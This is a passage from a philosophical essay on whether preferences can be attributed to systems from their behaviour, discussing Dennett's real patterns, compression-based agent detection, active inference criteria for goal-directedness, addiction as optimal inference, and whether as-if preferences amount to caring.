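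They illustrate the idea with a stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why its path is a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. For AlphaGo's network for choosing moves, "it wants to win at go" is much shorter than a mechanical description, which would consist mostly of a huge list of numbers. A thermostat falls in between, because the mechanical description and the one in terms of wants are both short and similar in length.

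In experiments, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions depended only on the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some errors. A description that gives a path probability P can encode that path in about −log₂ P bits, so we can compare the results with a plain list of moves, which takes two bits per move.

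| Path | List of moves | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles (25 moves) | 50 bits | 26 bits | 54 bits |
| Indirect route to the blue balloon (66 moves) | 132 bits | 121 bits | 104 bits |
| Random moves (100 moves) | 200 bits | 204 bits | 208 bits |

When the triangle runs in circles, the agent description is longer than the list, so it doesn't capture a real pattern. On the way to the blue balloon, both descriptions are shorter than the list, and the agent description is the shortest, even though the triangle took more than the 36 moves the shortest route needed. For the random path, neither description is shorter than the list, yet the method gives a probability of 0.92 that the triangle is a device. The method assumes that one of the two kinds of description is right, so a high probability for either doesn't show that it captures a pattern.

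The result also depends on which agents the observer considers. In another trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If the observer allowed agents only a single goal, the device description was shorter, at 93 bits against 133 for the agent description. If agents could change goals, the agent description took 44 bits.

McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some task, which they see as a challenge to this approach. In the grid experiments, Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem by allowing only four goals. The general version handles it better by allowing any goal but penalising longer descriptions. A goal of doing exactly what the system does is then possible but heavily penalised.

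The framework of McGregor and colleagues has no such penalty. They admit that it can't yet determine which of a system's permissible attributions are better or more natural. It also doesn't explain why the intentional stance works better for some systems than for others, which they call a crucial gap. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on what real agents can remember and compute.

### Does the choice of language decide the matter?

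The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. We could invent a code in which the single letter F stands for one particular picture of 900 dots. Dennett replies that the code has to work for every possible picture. It would then need so many names that some would be as long as the list of dots.

This excludes codes made for a single record, but many general languages remain. According to the invariance theorem, which Orseau and colleagues mention, the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two general programming languages differ by at most the length of a program that translates between them. If this translator takes 5,000 bits and "it seeks food" saves about 71,000 bits over 100,000 choices, changing the language can't make the pattern disappear.

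The smell rule's 70-bit lead over "it seeks food" is much less secure. If the two descriptions always make the same predictions, the lead stays the same however many choices we record, and a language with a short word for food but no short expression for "stronger smell" could make "it seeks food" the shorter description. With more data we can therefore show that there is a pattern, whatever the language, but not which of two equally accurate descriptions is simpler. To choose between them, we need situations in which their predictions differ, such as the one with the fan.

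The theorem also blurs the distinction between agents and devices. In a general language, we can describe a device as "a machine that works out how to reach this goal and then does it". Describing an agent as a device therefore adds little more than the length of the planning program. Agent descriptions can look short partly because they leave out that program's length. Orseau and colleagues point out that if we penalise devices but not agents for computing time, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating for this by, for example, doubling the penalty for describing a goal, but we can't tell from the system's behaviour that double is the right amount.

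In an active inference model, the statement "It prefers warmth by 2.2 nats" is short, but we can't predict behaviour from it without a generative model, a precision and a rule for choosing plans. Whether the full description is shorter than the alternatives depends on how much of it we treat as part of the language it is written in.

### Two patterns in one record

Two patterns may also fit the same behaviour equally well. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, who interpret Ella's beliefs and desires in different ways. They predict her behaviour equally well overall but sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. Each treats their own failed predictions as noise. Dennett holds that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact about which gives Ella's true beliefs.

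He contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that rival interpretations are like Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for the same temperature. Davidson's comparison fits the slot-machine players better, since Carla and the systematically mistaken Finn always behave alike. Compression hardly distinguishes them, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result about reversed rewards implies. Dennett's rules of interpretation favour Carla, because Finn's false beliefs need a special explanation. But those rules are assumptions about what a rational system ought to believe, and we can't derive them from the length of a description.

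Dennett accepts that simple systems leave a lot of room for interpretation. A thermostat's controller could regulate the water in a tank if we connected it to different equipment, so its states are barely about temperature. As we add a camera, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel, there are fewer other jobs the controller could do without changes to its internal organization. He thinks that such additions eventually leave only one interpretation in practice, though never in principle.

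McAllister (2026) raises a more radical objection in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*. We can describe any record as any pattern we like plus whatever noise makes up the difference. McAllister argues that we cannot tell from compression or successful prediction which patterns correspond to structures in the world. An experimenter could change the other causes at work until a genuine cause explained less of the data than a spurious pattern did. He concludes that all patterns have an equal claim to be real. Calling a preference a real pattern would then be trivial.

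The objection does show that a poor fit can hide a real cause. If hawks frightened the lizard on most trials, "it seeks food" might not shorten the record at all, even if the lizard still wanted the crickets. But McAllister also says that when a pattern fits new data badly, we have only learned that it comes with more noise, and that any cut-off would be arbitrary. For a choice between two equally likely options, a 50% error rate is a non-arbitrary cut-off, because a pattern that is wrong half the time gives no information about the choice. If "it seeks food" is still right 95% of the time in the next thousand trials and a rival has fallen to 50%, only "it seeks food" helps predict the lizard's choices, whatever terminology we use.

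In *Pattern Ontologies At Work*, Andersen also replies to critics who invent perverse patterns. Andersen argues that we have to rule examples in or out on methodological grounds, and that the bare definition of a pattern was never meant to do this. For preferences, these methods include testing an attribution in new situations against rival accounts that don't mention preferences.

### Emergent pattern realism

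Dennett introduced real patterns to defend talk of beliefs and desires, but philosophers have since applied the idea to emergent things in general, as Ladyman explains in *Patterns All The Way Up*. Wu and Jiang (2026) use it in *Reclaiming Realism for Active Inference Models* to defend realism about active inference. They agree with Kirchhoff and colleagues that the case for instrumentalism depends on too literal a standard for realism, but they think this diagnosis has limitations. On their own view, emergent pattern realism, a model can deserve a realist's commitment if it captures a weakly emergent pattern that exists independently of anyone's mind, even if the model is idealized and other models explain the same behaviour differently.

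*Strengthening Weak Emergence* explains weak emergence as meeting both of two conditions. The first is that we can't derive a system's large-scale states from its small-scale ones, in the usual sense that there is no shortcut to simulating the system step by step. The second is that we can compress a description of the large-scale states. The chess player in the Game of Life is a plausible example.

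If preferences are real patterns in behaviour, realists can say that an idealized model is right about those patterns. If the lizard's preference of 2.2 nats predicts its choices among rocks, burrows and lookouts better than other values do, the number could approximate a real regularity in those choices. The lizard's brain wouldn't have to contain the number, and the model could leave out a great deal.

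But a model can capture a real pattern without every part of it describing something real, as with the steam governor's supposed expectations. To defend realism about preferences in particular, Wu and Jiang would need cases where descriptions without preferences miss the pattern or have to be longer to capture it.

Their emphasis on mind-independence also sounds stronger than Dennett's position. He thinks patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, but he also defines a pattern as something an observer could recognize, and he thinks the choice between equally good patterns is up to us. At the end of *Real Patterns*, he declines to say whether his view is realism or instrumentalism.

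### Is a useful pattern a preference?

An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking second-best paths. Thinking of it this way helped the electrician work out how to protect a water pump. The description is useful and the regularity behind it is real, but few people would conclude that lightning wants anything. Compression might likewise show that attributing a preference to a lizard is useful without showing that the lizard wants anything.

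Dennett thinks separating systems that really have beliefs from those we merely treat as if they did would be an endless task. He prefers to ask how well the intentional stance works for each system. It works a little for lightning, better for clams, and very well for people. He answers the complaint that this makes belief depend on our limitations by saying that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work is an objective fact. A Martian that predicted every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still have missed something if it didn't see that many other movements would have placed the same order.

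I think this reply answers the charge that the pattern exists only in the observer's mind. But it doesn't show that the pattern consists of wanting, because the smell rule's success is just as objective. Someone who thinks a system can want something only if the outcome matters to it will require more than predictive success. A later section considers whether free-energy models can meet that requirement.

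Dennett would deny that there is anything more to find, but he argues that his test severely constrains a believer's internal organization, because a simple mechanism couldn't pass it across a wide range of situations. A lizard that finds crickets by smell, sight and memory needs some way to make all three guide the same search, whereas a thermostat needs only a sensor and a switch.

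## Must a system represent its goals to have preferences?

Dennett thinks only a system with a fairly elaborate internal organization could pass his test. Free-energy theorists have tried to say what that organization is, partly because their principle also covers clocks and cups of tea. They have proposed several criteria for distinguishing systems that pursue goals from those that merely settle into a state.

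### Clocks on a beam

In the seventeenth century, Christiaan Huygens noticed that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam fall into step. This happens because each pendulum slightly moves the beam, which moves the other pendulum. Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018), in *The Markov blankets of life*, treat the beam as a Markov blanket between the clocks. Once the clocks are in step, each carries information about the other. If we divide a swing into eight equally long stages, knowing one clock's stage removes 3 bits of uncertainty about the other's, compared with none for unrelated clocks. They therefore describe each pendulum as a model of the other and call the process "mere active inference".

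They accept that such a broad notion may explain nothing about autonomy, so they add a narrower one, "adaptive active inference". This requires a generative model with temporal depth, meaning one that covers future states and how they depend on what the system does. The system can then choose the action with the lowest expected free energy. In their example, an animal that can't swim is standing near a riverbank. It can't safely test the water by going in, so it has to keep away because of what it expects would happen.

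A pendulum fails this test because it has no options to compare. Kirchhoff and colleagues think that all living things pass, because an organism has to respond to disturbances before they kill it. But a reflex can do that without foresight. On their own account, natural selection could produce an expectation of staying dry, because animals that entered the river drowned. Selection could just as well produce a reflex to turn away from damp ground.

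They also hold that an organism can be a model of its surroundings without representing them, as a fish's body reflects how water flows. If a model of the future can be implicit in the same way, the reflex counts as such a model, and the criterion no longer distinguishes planning from reacting.

The bacterium *E. coli* can find food without comparing possible futures. It swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. It compares the concentration of food around it with the concentration a few seconds earlier, and tumbles less often when the concentration is rising, so it drifts towards food.

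### Actions that a system has to infer

*Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* classifies systems by which of their states affect which others. A "strange" particle has almost no random noise, and its active states affect its internal states only indirectly, through the outside world or the senses. Its internal states therefore have to infer its own actions, along with other hidden causes. The paper's example is a fish that seems to an observer to hunt for food. The fish "believes" that the water carries it to its food, and it swims because swimming makes this belief come true.

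Whether a system's active states directly affect its internal states is a fact about the system, but only after we have decided which states are active and which are internal. Kirchhoff and colleagues loosely treat position as an active state for the clocks. A pendulum then isn't strange, because the force on it depends directly on the position of the beam. A lizard is strange if its internal states are its brain activity, since the position of its legs affects its brain mainly through sensory nerves. It isn't strange if its internal state is its core temperature, because working muscles warm the core directly. A thermostat seems to be strange, since its heater affects its control circuit only by warming the sensor.

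The bacterium has the right connections, because its swimming affects its internal chemistry mainly by taking it to places with more or less food. Noise is a problem, because food molecules reach its receptors partly by chance. But the paper mentions that we may be able to describe a particle with noisy senses as noiseless by counting the noise as part of the outside world, which could change the bacterium's category without any change in the bacterium itself.

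### How far ahead a system looks

Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use temporal depth to distinguish kinds of goal-directedness. Tea cools towards room temperature at a rate that depends only on the present difference between the two temperatures. Someone who adds cold milk to the tea acts on a belief about what the milk will do. Beni and Friston define goals in this fuller sense as intended future states, which may never come about. They attribute such goals to animals that anticipate the results of their actions, but not to cooling tea, evolution or single cells. Friston co-authored all three proposals, but they differ on the bacterium.

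| Criterion | Pendulum | Bacterium | Planning animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive active inference | No | Yes, like all living things | Yes |
| Strange particle | No | Depends on how we treat the noise | Yes, if its internal states are brain activity |
| Model of the future results of its actions | No | No | Yes |

The temporal depth of an animal's planning can affect what it does. Suppose a lizard's burrow has an even chance of being warm each hour. To reach a rock that is warm nine times in ten, the lizard must first spend an hour wading through a cold stream. With the 0.9 to 0.1 preference for warmth, an hour in the burrow scores 0.51 nats, the hour in the stream scores 2.30, and an hour on the rock scores zero, where lower is better. A lizard that adds up the scores for the next four hours will stay in the burrow, because staying totals 2.04 and crossing totals 2.30. A lizard that looks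 five hours ahead will cross, because staying now totals 2.55 and crossing still totals 2.30.

Seeing the lizard cross doesn't prove that it looked five hours ahead, since it might have inherited or learned a habit of crossing. We could get better evidence by letting it see from the burrow that a fallen tree now shades the rock. A lizard that plans should stay in the burrow, while one that acts from habit will cross as usual. Brain recordings might also help, if activity that normally accompanies the crossing appeared before the lizard set out.

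Beni and Friston don't offer a test of this kind. They acknowledge that we could model natural selection as if it had foresight, but reply that it lacks temporal depth. Without an independent way to measure temporal depth, this reply amounts to repeating that natural selection lacks foresight.

Beni and Friston also call the cooling tea "Markovian", because its future depends only on its present state, and contrast it with agents that plan. But this contrast depends on what we include in the present state. The bacterium keeps a record of earlier food concentrations in chemical tags on its receptors, so its future depends on its past unless we count those tags as part of its present state. Likewise, a planner's expectations about tomorrow are part of the present state of its brain. Beni and Friston warn in a footnote that these models are too idealized to support direct conclusions about the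 nature and extent of agency.

### Is an expected outcome a desire?

Even a system that plans might have expectations but no desires. Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit: a belief should change to match the world, while the world should change to match a desire. Some versions of predictive processing, the theory that the brain works by reducing errors in its predictions, use predictions as both beliefs and desires. In *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, Yon, Heyes and Press argue that a single state can't serve as both at once.

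Yon and colleagues give the example of reaching for a mug. According to free-energy theories, the brain predicts that the hand is already at the mug, and reflexes make the prediction true. This works only if the brain gives the prediction more weight than the evidence that the hand is somewhere else. Suppose the mug is 40 cm away, and the brain averages the predicted and sensed positions, weighted by their precision. If the prediction is nine times as precise, the estimate is 36 cm, which will move the hand most of the way but is badly wrong about where the hand is now. With the weights reversed, the estimate is 4 cm, which is nearly right but will hardly move the hand. Yet people can keep track of their hand while they reach, and correct its path if something disturbs it. Yon and colleagues add that people with addictions can feel compelled to take a drug they don't expect to enjoy.

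Bruineberg's *Active Inference and the Primacy of the 'I Can'* considers someone standing under a scalding shower. All the evidence supports the hypothesis that the water is too hot, and further tests would only confirm it. But the brain has to treat this hypothesis as extremely improbable for the person to turn the tap. Bruineberg compares the brain to a "crooked scientist" who changes the world to protect a favourite theory.

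*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, by Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, recounts a problem about learning raised by the philosopher Colin Klein. The prediction "when I am thirsty, I drink water" can make people drink only if it survives long periods without water. But it should change as soon as they learn that the water is contaminated. A theory that uses only predictions has to include exceptions for all such cases in advance, whereas if desires are separate from predictions, a person can stop wanting the water.

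Andy Clark replies in *Beyond desire* (2020) that a single construct can play the roles of both belief and desire. On this view, desires are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which can cause action. Junker and colleagues explain that these beliefs are predictions about what we would observe if we acted in a certain way, and that their precision determines how strongly they move us. In *Born to act* (2025), Krupnik also considers the division between belief and desire unnecessary, and defines desire as a series of inferences that runs from the agent's emotional state down to the precision of particular plans.

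These replies show how desires and beliefs could be the same kind of state. But a system would still need separate representations of what it wanted and what it got in order to compare them.

Smith and colleagues argue that models of movement need no desires, whereas models of decision-making contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly. Junker and colleagues point out that standard planning models keep preferred outcomes in a table separate from the agent's beliefs about the world. In their example, an agent prefers to see red but finds only blue wherever it goes. It comes to expect blue, but its table of preferences stays the same, so it still prefers red.

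A separate table of preferences isn't enough if it changes in the same way as the beliefs. Junker and colleagues discuss a model by Sajid and colleagues in which agents learn their preferences by counting what they observe. Suppose a lizard starts with one count each for warm and cold, then has three warm mornings and nine cold ones. Its counts are now 4 and 10, so it "prefers" cold by ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. In Sajid and colleagues' simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out obstacles.

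We can look for this separation in real animals. Anna and Bela, the two lizards from an earlier section, both always basked. Anna did so because she was confident of sun, and Bela because she minded missing it nine times as much as basking under cloud. Suppose both learn that the sun shines on only one morning in three. Anna will now hide when her skin is cool. Bela will still bask, because although cool skin makes sun only one-eighth as probable as cloud, she minds missing it nine times as much. The new evidence about the weather therefore reveals a difference between them that their earlier behaviour did not.

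It is hard to find separate beliefs and desires in a bacterium. The same chemical change registers rising food levels and keeps the bacterium swimming, so new information could not alter its "belief" about the food without also altering its "desire" for it.

### Measuring agency in a maze

*Active Inference* proposes using these models to assess agency in AI systems and sets three criteria. A system must act on its own beliefs and desires (intentionality), its actions must follow from its understanding of the world (rationality), and an observer must be able to trace those actions to the internal states that caused them (explainability). Active inference agents that plan meet all three by design.

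The paper measures degrees of agency using empowerment, the maximum amount of information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. It calculates this from the agent's own beliefs about what each action will lead to. In its example, an agent in a T-shaped maze can go left, right or down. One arm, chosen at random, contains cheese and the other a shock, and an agent that enters either arm can't leave. Going down reveals a cue to where the cheese is.

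At first, the left and right arms offer the same 50% chance of cheese, so the agent effectively has two options and an empowerment of log₂ 2, or 1 bit. After it sees the cue, its three actions lead to three different observations, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If it enters an arm before seeing the cue, every later action has the same result and its empowerment falls to zero. The paper describes these levels as intermediate, high and low agency.

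The measure captures how knowledge gives an agent more control, but the differences here are between situations, not kinds of agent. A single move can take the same agent from 1 bit to 1.585 bits or to zero. The paper recommends physically constraining systems with zero agency and influencing the preferences of those with high agency, so the way it recommends controlling this agent would change as the agent moved through the maze.

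Preferences don't enter the calculation. An agent that didn't care whether it got cheese or a shock would also have 1.585 bits after seeing the cue. An agent that happened to enter the arm with the cheese would have what it wanted but no empowerment. The paper considers a version that counts only what the agent would actually do, but an agent that loves cheese would then always score zero, because its preference leaves it only one course of action.

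The score also depends on how the modeller divides up the observations. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent also observes its own position, so each action has a distinct result and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has seen the cue. The paper suggests counting only the kinds of observation the agent has preferences about. This would help with a simulated agent, but for any other system someone would first have to work out its preferences, which is often the hardest part.

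### A property of the system or of the model?

The forum post *The two conceptions of active inference* distinguishes active inference as a physical theory, which trivially applies to humans if it applies to agents at all, from active inference as an architecture that a brain may or may not have. Saying that a lizard has temporal depth and separate preferences is informative only as a claim about its architecture, because a modeller can replace any planner with a list of what it would do after every possible series of sensations, and can invent beliefs that make a reflex look like a plan.

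The fallen tree and the run of cloudy mornings test the lizard itself, because they show which new information changes its behaviour. A list could reproduce the results only if someone already knew them or worked out what a planner would do. The tests require that the lizard's information about the world can change while what it pursues stays the same, but they don't require it to contain anything like a sentence or a table of numbers.

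A thermostat meets the requirement of an explicit goal better than a bacterium does. Its set-point is a separate part that represents a temperature, and turning the dial changes the target temperature without changing the thermostat's reading of the room. But the thermostat never compares possible futures, so it has an explicit goal without temporal depth. A theorist who wants to attribute preferences to lizards but not to thermostats therefore can't rely on the explicit goal alone. If the theorist requires both properties, a chess program that searches for winning moves will qualify, and anyone who doubts that it wants to win will have to name a further condition.

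## Can a system fall short of a preference that is read off from what it does?

A chess program that plays to win sometimes loses, and we can say it failed because we know its goal without looking at the result. If we inferred its preference from its results instead, a program that lost every game would count as preferring to lose and would never fail. A preference sets a standard that a system can fail to meet. If a method of attributing preferences rules out such failure, we may doubt that it attributes preferences at all.

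The steady-state density allows brief departures. A lizard that is warm on 90% of mornings has departed from its preference when it wakes up cold. But it can't depart too often. If P is the distribution of states that the lizard actually occupies and P* is the one it prefers, then

average surprisal = entropy of P + KL[P || P*]

The divergence measures how far the lizard falls short of its preference in the long run. If we read the preference off from the behaviour, P* equals P, so the divergence is zero by definition. If cold mornings then become as common as warm ones, we must count the lizard as having become indifferent between them rather than as failing half the time.

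### Illness, ageing and death

Suppose a lizard is healthy for four years and active on 90% of days. It then catches a chronic infection, and for its last six years it is active on 20% of days and listless on the rest. What it prefers depends on which part of the record we use.

| Record | Active | Listless | Dead | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The healthy years | 90% | 10% | 0% | Active over listless by 2.2 nats |
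| The years of illness | 20% | 80% | 0% | Listless over active by 1.4 nats |
| The whole life | 48% | 52% | 0% | Listless over active by 0.1 nats |
| The century after hatching | 4.8% | 5.2% | 90% | Dead over active by 2.9 nats |

If a vet had cured the lizard in its ninth year, its active days afterwards would have been improbable given the record of its illness, so the cure would have taken it away from what it preferred.

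Ageing causes a similar problem. If a lizard's top speed falls steadily from 3 metres per second to 1 over its life, it spends equal time at every top speed in between, so the whole record shows no preference among them. If we use only the last month of the record, the lizard always prefers roughly its current top speed, however slow that is.

Da Costa and colleagues apply the framework to systems that persist "during some timescale of interest", which seems to exclude the century in the table. The restriction is necessary because if a lizard has even a tiny chance of dying each day and none of coming back to life, its only steady state, strictly, is a density that puts all the probability on its being dead.

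A modeller could consider only lizards that are still alive, which would rule out death as a preferred state but not illness. Suppose that each year 10% of healthy lizards catch an incurable infection and 5% die, while 10% of infected lizards die. If all the lizards start healthy, 61% of the survivors are infected after ten years and 90% after thirty, and the share keeps rising towards 100%. An incurable illness that kills slowly enough therefore becomes the preferred state of living lizards. We could avoid this by choosing a period when the lizard was well, but we would already need to know what counts as being well.

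In *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) describes what an observer would record over several weeks of the author's life. Nave would often make and drink coffee, but would hardly ever drink champagne in hotel bars. If Nave were a steady-state system, those weeks would reveal a lifetime's behaviour. They would also show a strong preference for coffee over champagne, although Nave's behaviour after a pay rise might disprove it.

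In *A Drive to Survive*, Nave says the central claim of the free energy principle is that, to survive, a living system must keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. A tadpole that turns into a frog abandons the pattern it has shown all its life, but nobody would say it has failed.

### Addiction as optimal inference

People with addictions may harm themselves for years, so a theory of addiction has to explain lasting failure. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, propose that the harm can come from sound inference under an unusual model of the world. They cite the complete class theorem to argue that we can always redescribe "broken" inference as sound inference from odd priors.

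Their example is a game lasting four or eight rounds. The player has an offer of between 9 and 35 pence, and can accept it or wait in the hope that it turns into 80 pence. With each round, the offer becomes more likely to disappear and less likely to turn into 80 pence.

Suppose the offer is 20 pence and there is one round left to wait. The offer has a 50% chance of disappearing, a 10% chance of becoming 80 pence and a 40% chance of staying the same. Waiting is worth 16 pence on average, so someone who wants money should accept. A player who thinks the offer has only a 10% chance of disappearing and an 80% chance of staying the same will value waiting at 24 pence, and will wait. Waiting is the right choice given that belief, although it costs the player an average of 4 pence each time.

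In Schwartenbeck and colleagues' simulations, players who underestimated this risk waited too long. Players with a low prior precision (little confidence that a plan would work) accepted early and erratically. The researchers suggest that people with addictions have both traits. They had already fitted the model to volunteers' choices in the game, but the paper has no data from patients, and its claim about addiction is a hypothesis.

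The approach could still help psychiatrists, because different problems can produce similar behaviour. Players who overestimate the risk also accept early, and Schwartenbeck and colleagues connect this pattern with anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder. If a clinician only counted lost winnings, these players would look much like the ones with low precision. The clinician might be able to tell them apart by fitting a model, partly because players with low precision make more scattered choices. Learning the real odds might help someone who overestimates the risk, but someone who can't stick to a plan might need different help. The researchers also hope to use such models to predict relapse and judge whether treatment is working.

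Calling the priors "suboptimal" requires a standard. Schwartenbeck and colleagues compare patients' behaviour with what our own beliefs about the world would recommend, with the behaviour of control subjects, and with the choices that would earn the most money. One of the faults, a false belief about the game, can also count as a failure within the free-energy model itself, because it increases surprisal. The player who expects the offer to disappear 10% of the time, and sees it disappear 50% of the time, incurs an average of 0.53 nats of extra surprisal with each wait.

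Suppose someone's prior preference assigns a probability of 0.9 to taking a drug on any given day, and they take it on nine days out of ten. The divergence between what they prefer and what they get is zero, even if the drug is killing them. To say that something has gone wrong, we have to appeal to their health, their other goals or what they say about their life.

The therapy that Chamberlin describes relies on the last of these. Client and therapist start with a symptom the client wants to get rid of, then look for the belief that makes it necessary. For example, a client might be unable to speak in meetings because they used to be punished for speaking up at home. Chamberlin calls such priors suboptimal when they fit the real world poorly, and notes that a symptom can suit one context and not another. When clients find the belief, they often realize at once that it conflicts with other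 things they know.

The client's complaint therefore gives the therapist a standard that the symptom fails to meet. But complaining is also behaviour. If we chose a prior that made everything the client does optimal, the complaint and the symptom would both be optimal, and the complaint would no longer be evidence that the symptom falls short.

### Aiming and missing

A defender of free-energy models can reply that a target in a planning model, like the thermostat setting in the room with the broken window, doesn't have to match what happens. Da Costa and colleagues describe a preference as something an agent believes it is likely to work towards, and an agent can work towards something without getting it.

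The sick lizard is active on only 20% of days. If its target is still 90%, for example, it falls short by 1.36 nats. The free-energy mathematics measures this gap precisely, but only after someone has supplied the target. We could estimate the target from the lizard's choices instead of its condition. If it keeps dragging itself towards the warm rock and collapsing on the way, we could infer a preference for warmth that we couldn't infer from its temperature.

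This allows for bad luck and weakness, but not for persistently bad choices. If we assume that a lizard always picks the plan that best suits its preferences, and it keeps choosing the shade, we have to conclude that it prefers shade, unless we attribute false beliefs to it. Under the same assumption, an addiction counts as a strong preference for the drug.

A better way to find the target is to look at how the body regulates its temperature. A person with a fever and a person with heatstroke may both have a temperature of 40 °C. While a fever is rising, the person shivers and asks for blankets because the brain has raised the body's target temperature. In heatstroke, the body gets hotter although its target is still about 37 °C. Their temperature records could look the same, but only the person with heatstroke is missing the target. We can write either target as a prior preference, but we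 learn which one is correct from physiology.

Even then, a body's target may not be a good one. A fever can help fight an infection, but it can also rise high enough to do harm, even when that temperature is the body's target.

### Letting evolution set the target

Some theorists take the target from an animal's ancestry. *The Problems with Prediction* discusses this as a reply to three cases from Gershman and Daw, who doubt that animals value whatever is probable for them. The first amphibian on land was far from its usual state, but we wouldn't conclude that it should have returned to the water. A wolf that finds unusually many deer has no reason to eat only as much as its ancestors usually did. And someone who has always been poor shouldn't refuse a winning lottery ticket because being rich would be unusual. The reply is that evolution gave the lottery winner a "deep" prior for being well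 fed, which the money helps to satisfy.

On this view, chronic illness can be a failure however long it lasts, because six years of infection don't alter the deep priors that evolution gave the lizard. But ordinary priors change with experience, so something has to keep the deep ones fixed. *The Problems with Prediction* suggests that they could be built into the body, for instance into its metabolism. The view is also open to the triviality charge again if theorists may posit whichever deep prior suits the case.

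The preference we attribute depends on the choice of population as well as the choice of time window. If an animal's deep prior is for whatever is most common in its species, and most wild lizards carry parasites, then lizards prefer to have parasites. By the same standard, the first amphibian on land should have returned to the water.

Biologists can avoid this result by talking about functions instead of frequencies. On a common account, the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive and reproduce. A heart that pumps badly is then failing, even if it is on a hospital ward where most hearts pump badly. This is a real standard that doesn't depend on what the individual usually does, but it comes from the theory of natural selection, and we can state it without mentioning free energy.

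A free-energy theorist might answer that natural selection is itself a form of inference, a proposal that *The Problems with Prediction* also describes. The arithmetic matches in simple cases. If two types of lizard are equally common, and one leaves three times as many offspring as the other, its share of the next generation rises from a half to three-quarters. A hypothesis with even odds would gain the same amount from evidence that favoured it three to one. But this calculation favours whatever reproduces, so a type that keeps spreading can't be failing by its standard. The calculation also doesn't measure how well any individual lizard is doing.

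### Existence as a standard

Hohwy argued in 2021 that the free energy principle can supply a standard without help from biology. He begins with an old problem about meaning, which is that knowing what an animal would do doesn't seem to tell us what it should do. Suppose an animal that has always reacted to dogs in a certain way now reacts the same way to a sheep. We want to say that it has mistaken the sheep for a dog, but its behaviour fits equally well with a concept that covered both dogs and sheep all along, in which case it has made no mistake.

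Hohwy's solution starts from the claim that a self-organizing system can keep existing only if it mostly avoids surprising states. It does this by reducing its free energy, which brings its approximate beliefs closer to the exact ones that Bayes' rule prescribes. So a system that does what it must to exist also comes closer to believing what it should. Free energy has to fall only on average, so the system can still make mistakes, such as taking a sheep for a dog.

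For beliefs, this standard does come from the mathematics, because the divergence between approximate and exact beliefs is one of the terms in free energy. (The version of the physical argument that stipulates a divergence of zero rules out error.) But these beliefs are exact only relative to the system's own model. A player whose model fixes the risk of losing the offer at 10% can follow Bayes' rule perfectly and keep losing money.

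The argument helps less with preferences. On Hohwy's account, a good plan brings a system close to the states it expects to occupy, but we still need to know why those are the right states to expect. If they are right because they keep the system in existence, the infected lizard met the standard on every day of its six-year illness. Its only lasting failure would be death, after which it would no longer exist to fall short of the standard.

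Hohwy also holds that minimizing surprisal is what existing consists in for such systems, not something they do in order to survive. This avoids assuming a goal at the outset, but the analysis doesn't provide one either, because a system that must do something to exist need not be one that ought to exist.

Nave compares the free-energy account of survival with the work of the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who thought that an organism staying alive and a pendulum settling at its lowest point differ only in complexity. Ashby defined survival as keeping certain essential variables within "assigned" limits, which he also called physiological. We could assign limits to the pendulum too, but it would be odd to say that a pendulum that kept swinging had failed by its own standard. A physiologist setting limits for a lizard's temperature, by contrast, would base them on what damages lizards.

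An animal may not be trying to stay alive. Many female octopuses stop eating while they guard their eggs, and die around the time the eggs hatch. Such an octopus fails by the standard of continued existence but succeeds by the standard of natural selection. A modeller could easily give her a prior preference for hatched eggs over food, but we would still not know whether dying this way was bad for her.

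## Can an as-if preference account for caring?

A system cares, in the relevant sense, if outcomes matter to it, so that it has something to gain or lose by its own standard. Dying beside her eggs can be bad for the octopus only if she has something to lose, and a modeller can assign her a prior preference without finding out whether she does.

Nave considers a control room near Reading that runs much of Britain's electricity network. It monitors millions of sensors and holds the power lines at 400 kilovolts. If forecasts show that millions of people are about to make their morning coffee, it can instruct a power station in Wales to release water from a mountain reservoir. We could describe the control room as having a prior preference, a bell curve centred on 400 kilovolts with a standard deviation of 5. It would then prefer 400 to 390 by 2 nats. Because it acts on predictions, it does better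 than a thermostat on the graded criteria of agency discussed earlier. Nave denies that a blackout would matter to the control room, though it would matter to a great many people.

The example supports a short argument:

1. A system cares only if some outcomes matter to the system itself.
2. We can correctly attribute an as-if preference to a system to which nothing matters.
3. Having an as-if preference is therefore not enough for caring.

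One example is enough to establish the second premise. If someone insists that the voltage does matter to the control centre, there are much simpler examples. The cybernetician Ashby held that every machine "selects" a state as it settles into equilibrium, and his examples included a cube resting on one face. To reject the premise altogether, we would have to say that lying flat matters to the cube, which Nave calls "mathematically-motivated animism".

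Perhaps every system that cares has an as-if preference, but having one isn't enough to make a system care, just as having mass isn't enough to make something an animal.

A stronger version says that wherever there is an as-if preference, if anything matters, it matters only to the interpreter. We call 400 kilovolts a goal because the control centre reliably achieves it and we want it to. A lizard's warmth would likewise be a goal only from a biologist's point of view. But we can't infer this about the lizard from the control centre. The stronger version also leads to a regress. Nave points out that people who make purposes relative to ours eventually have to explain what allows us to have purposes. If an interpreter's caring came from another interpreter, we would need a third to explain the second, and so on. Some systems must therefore care in their own right, though this argument is compatible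 with all of them being human.

### Is caring just a richer pattern?

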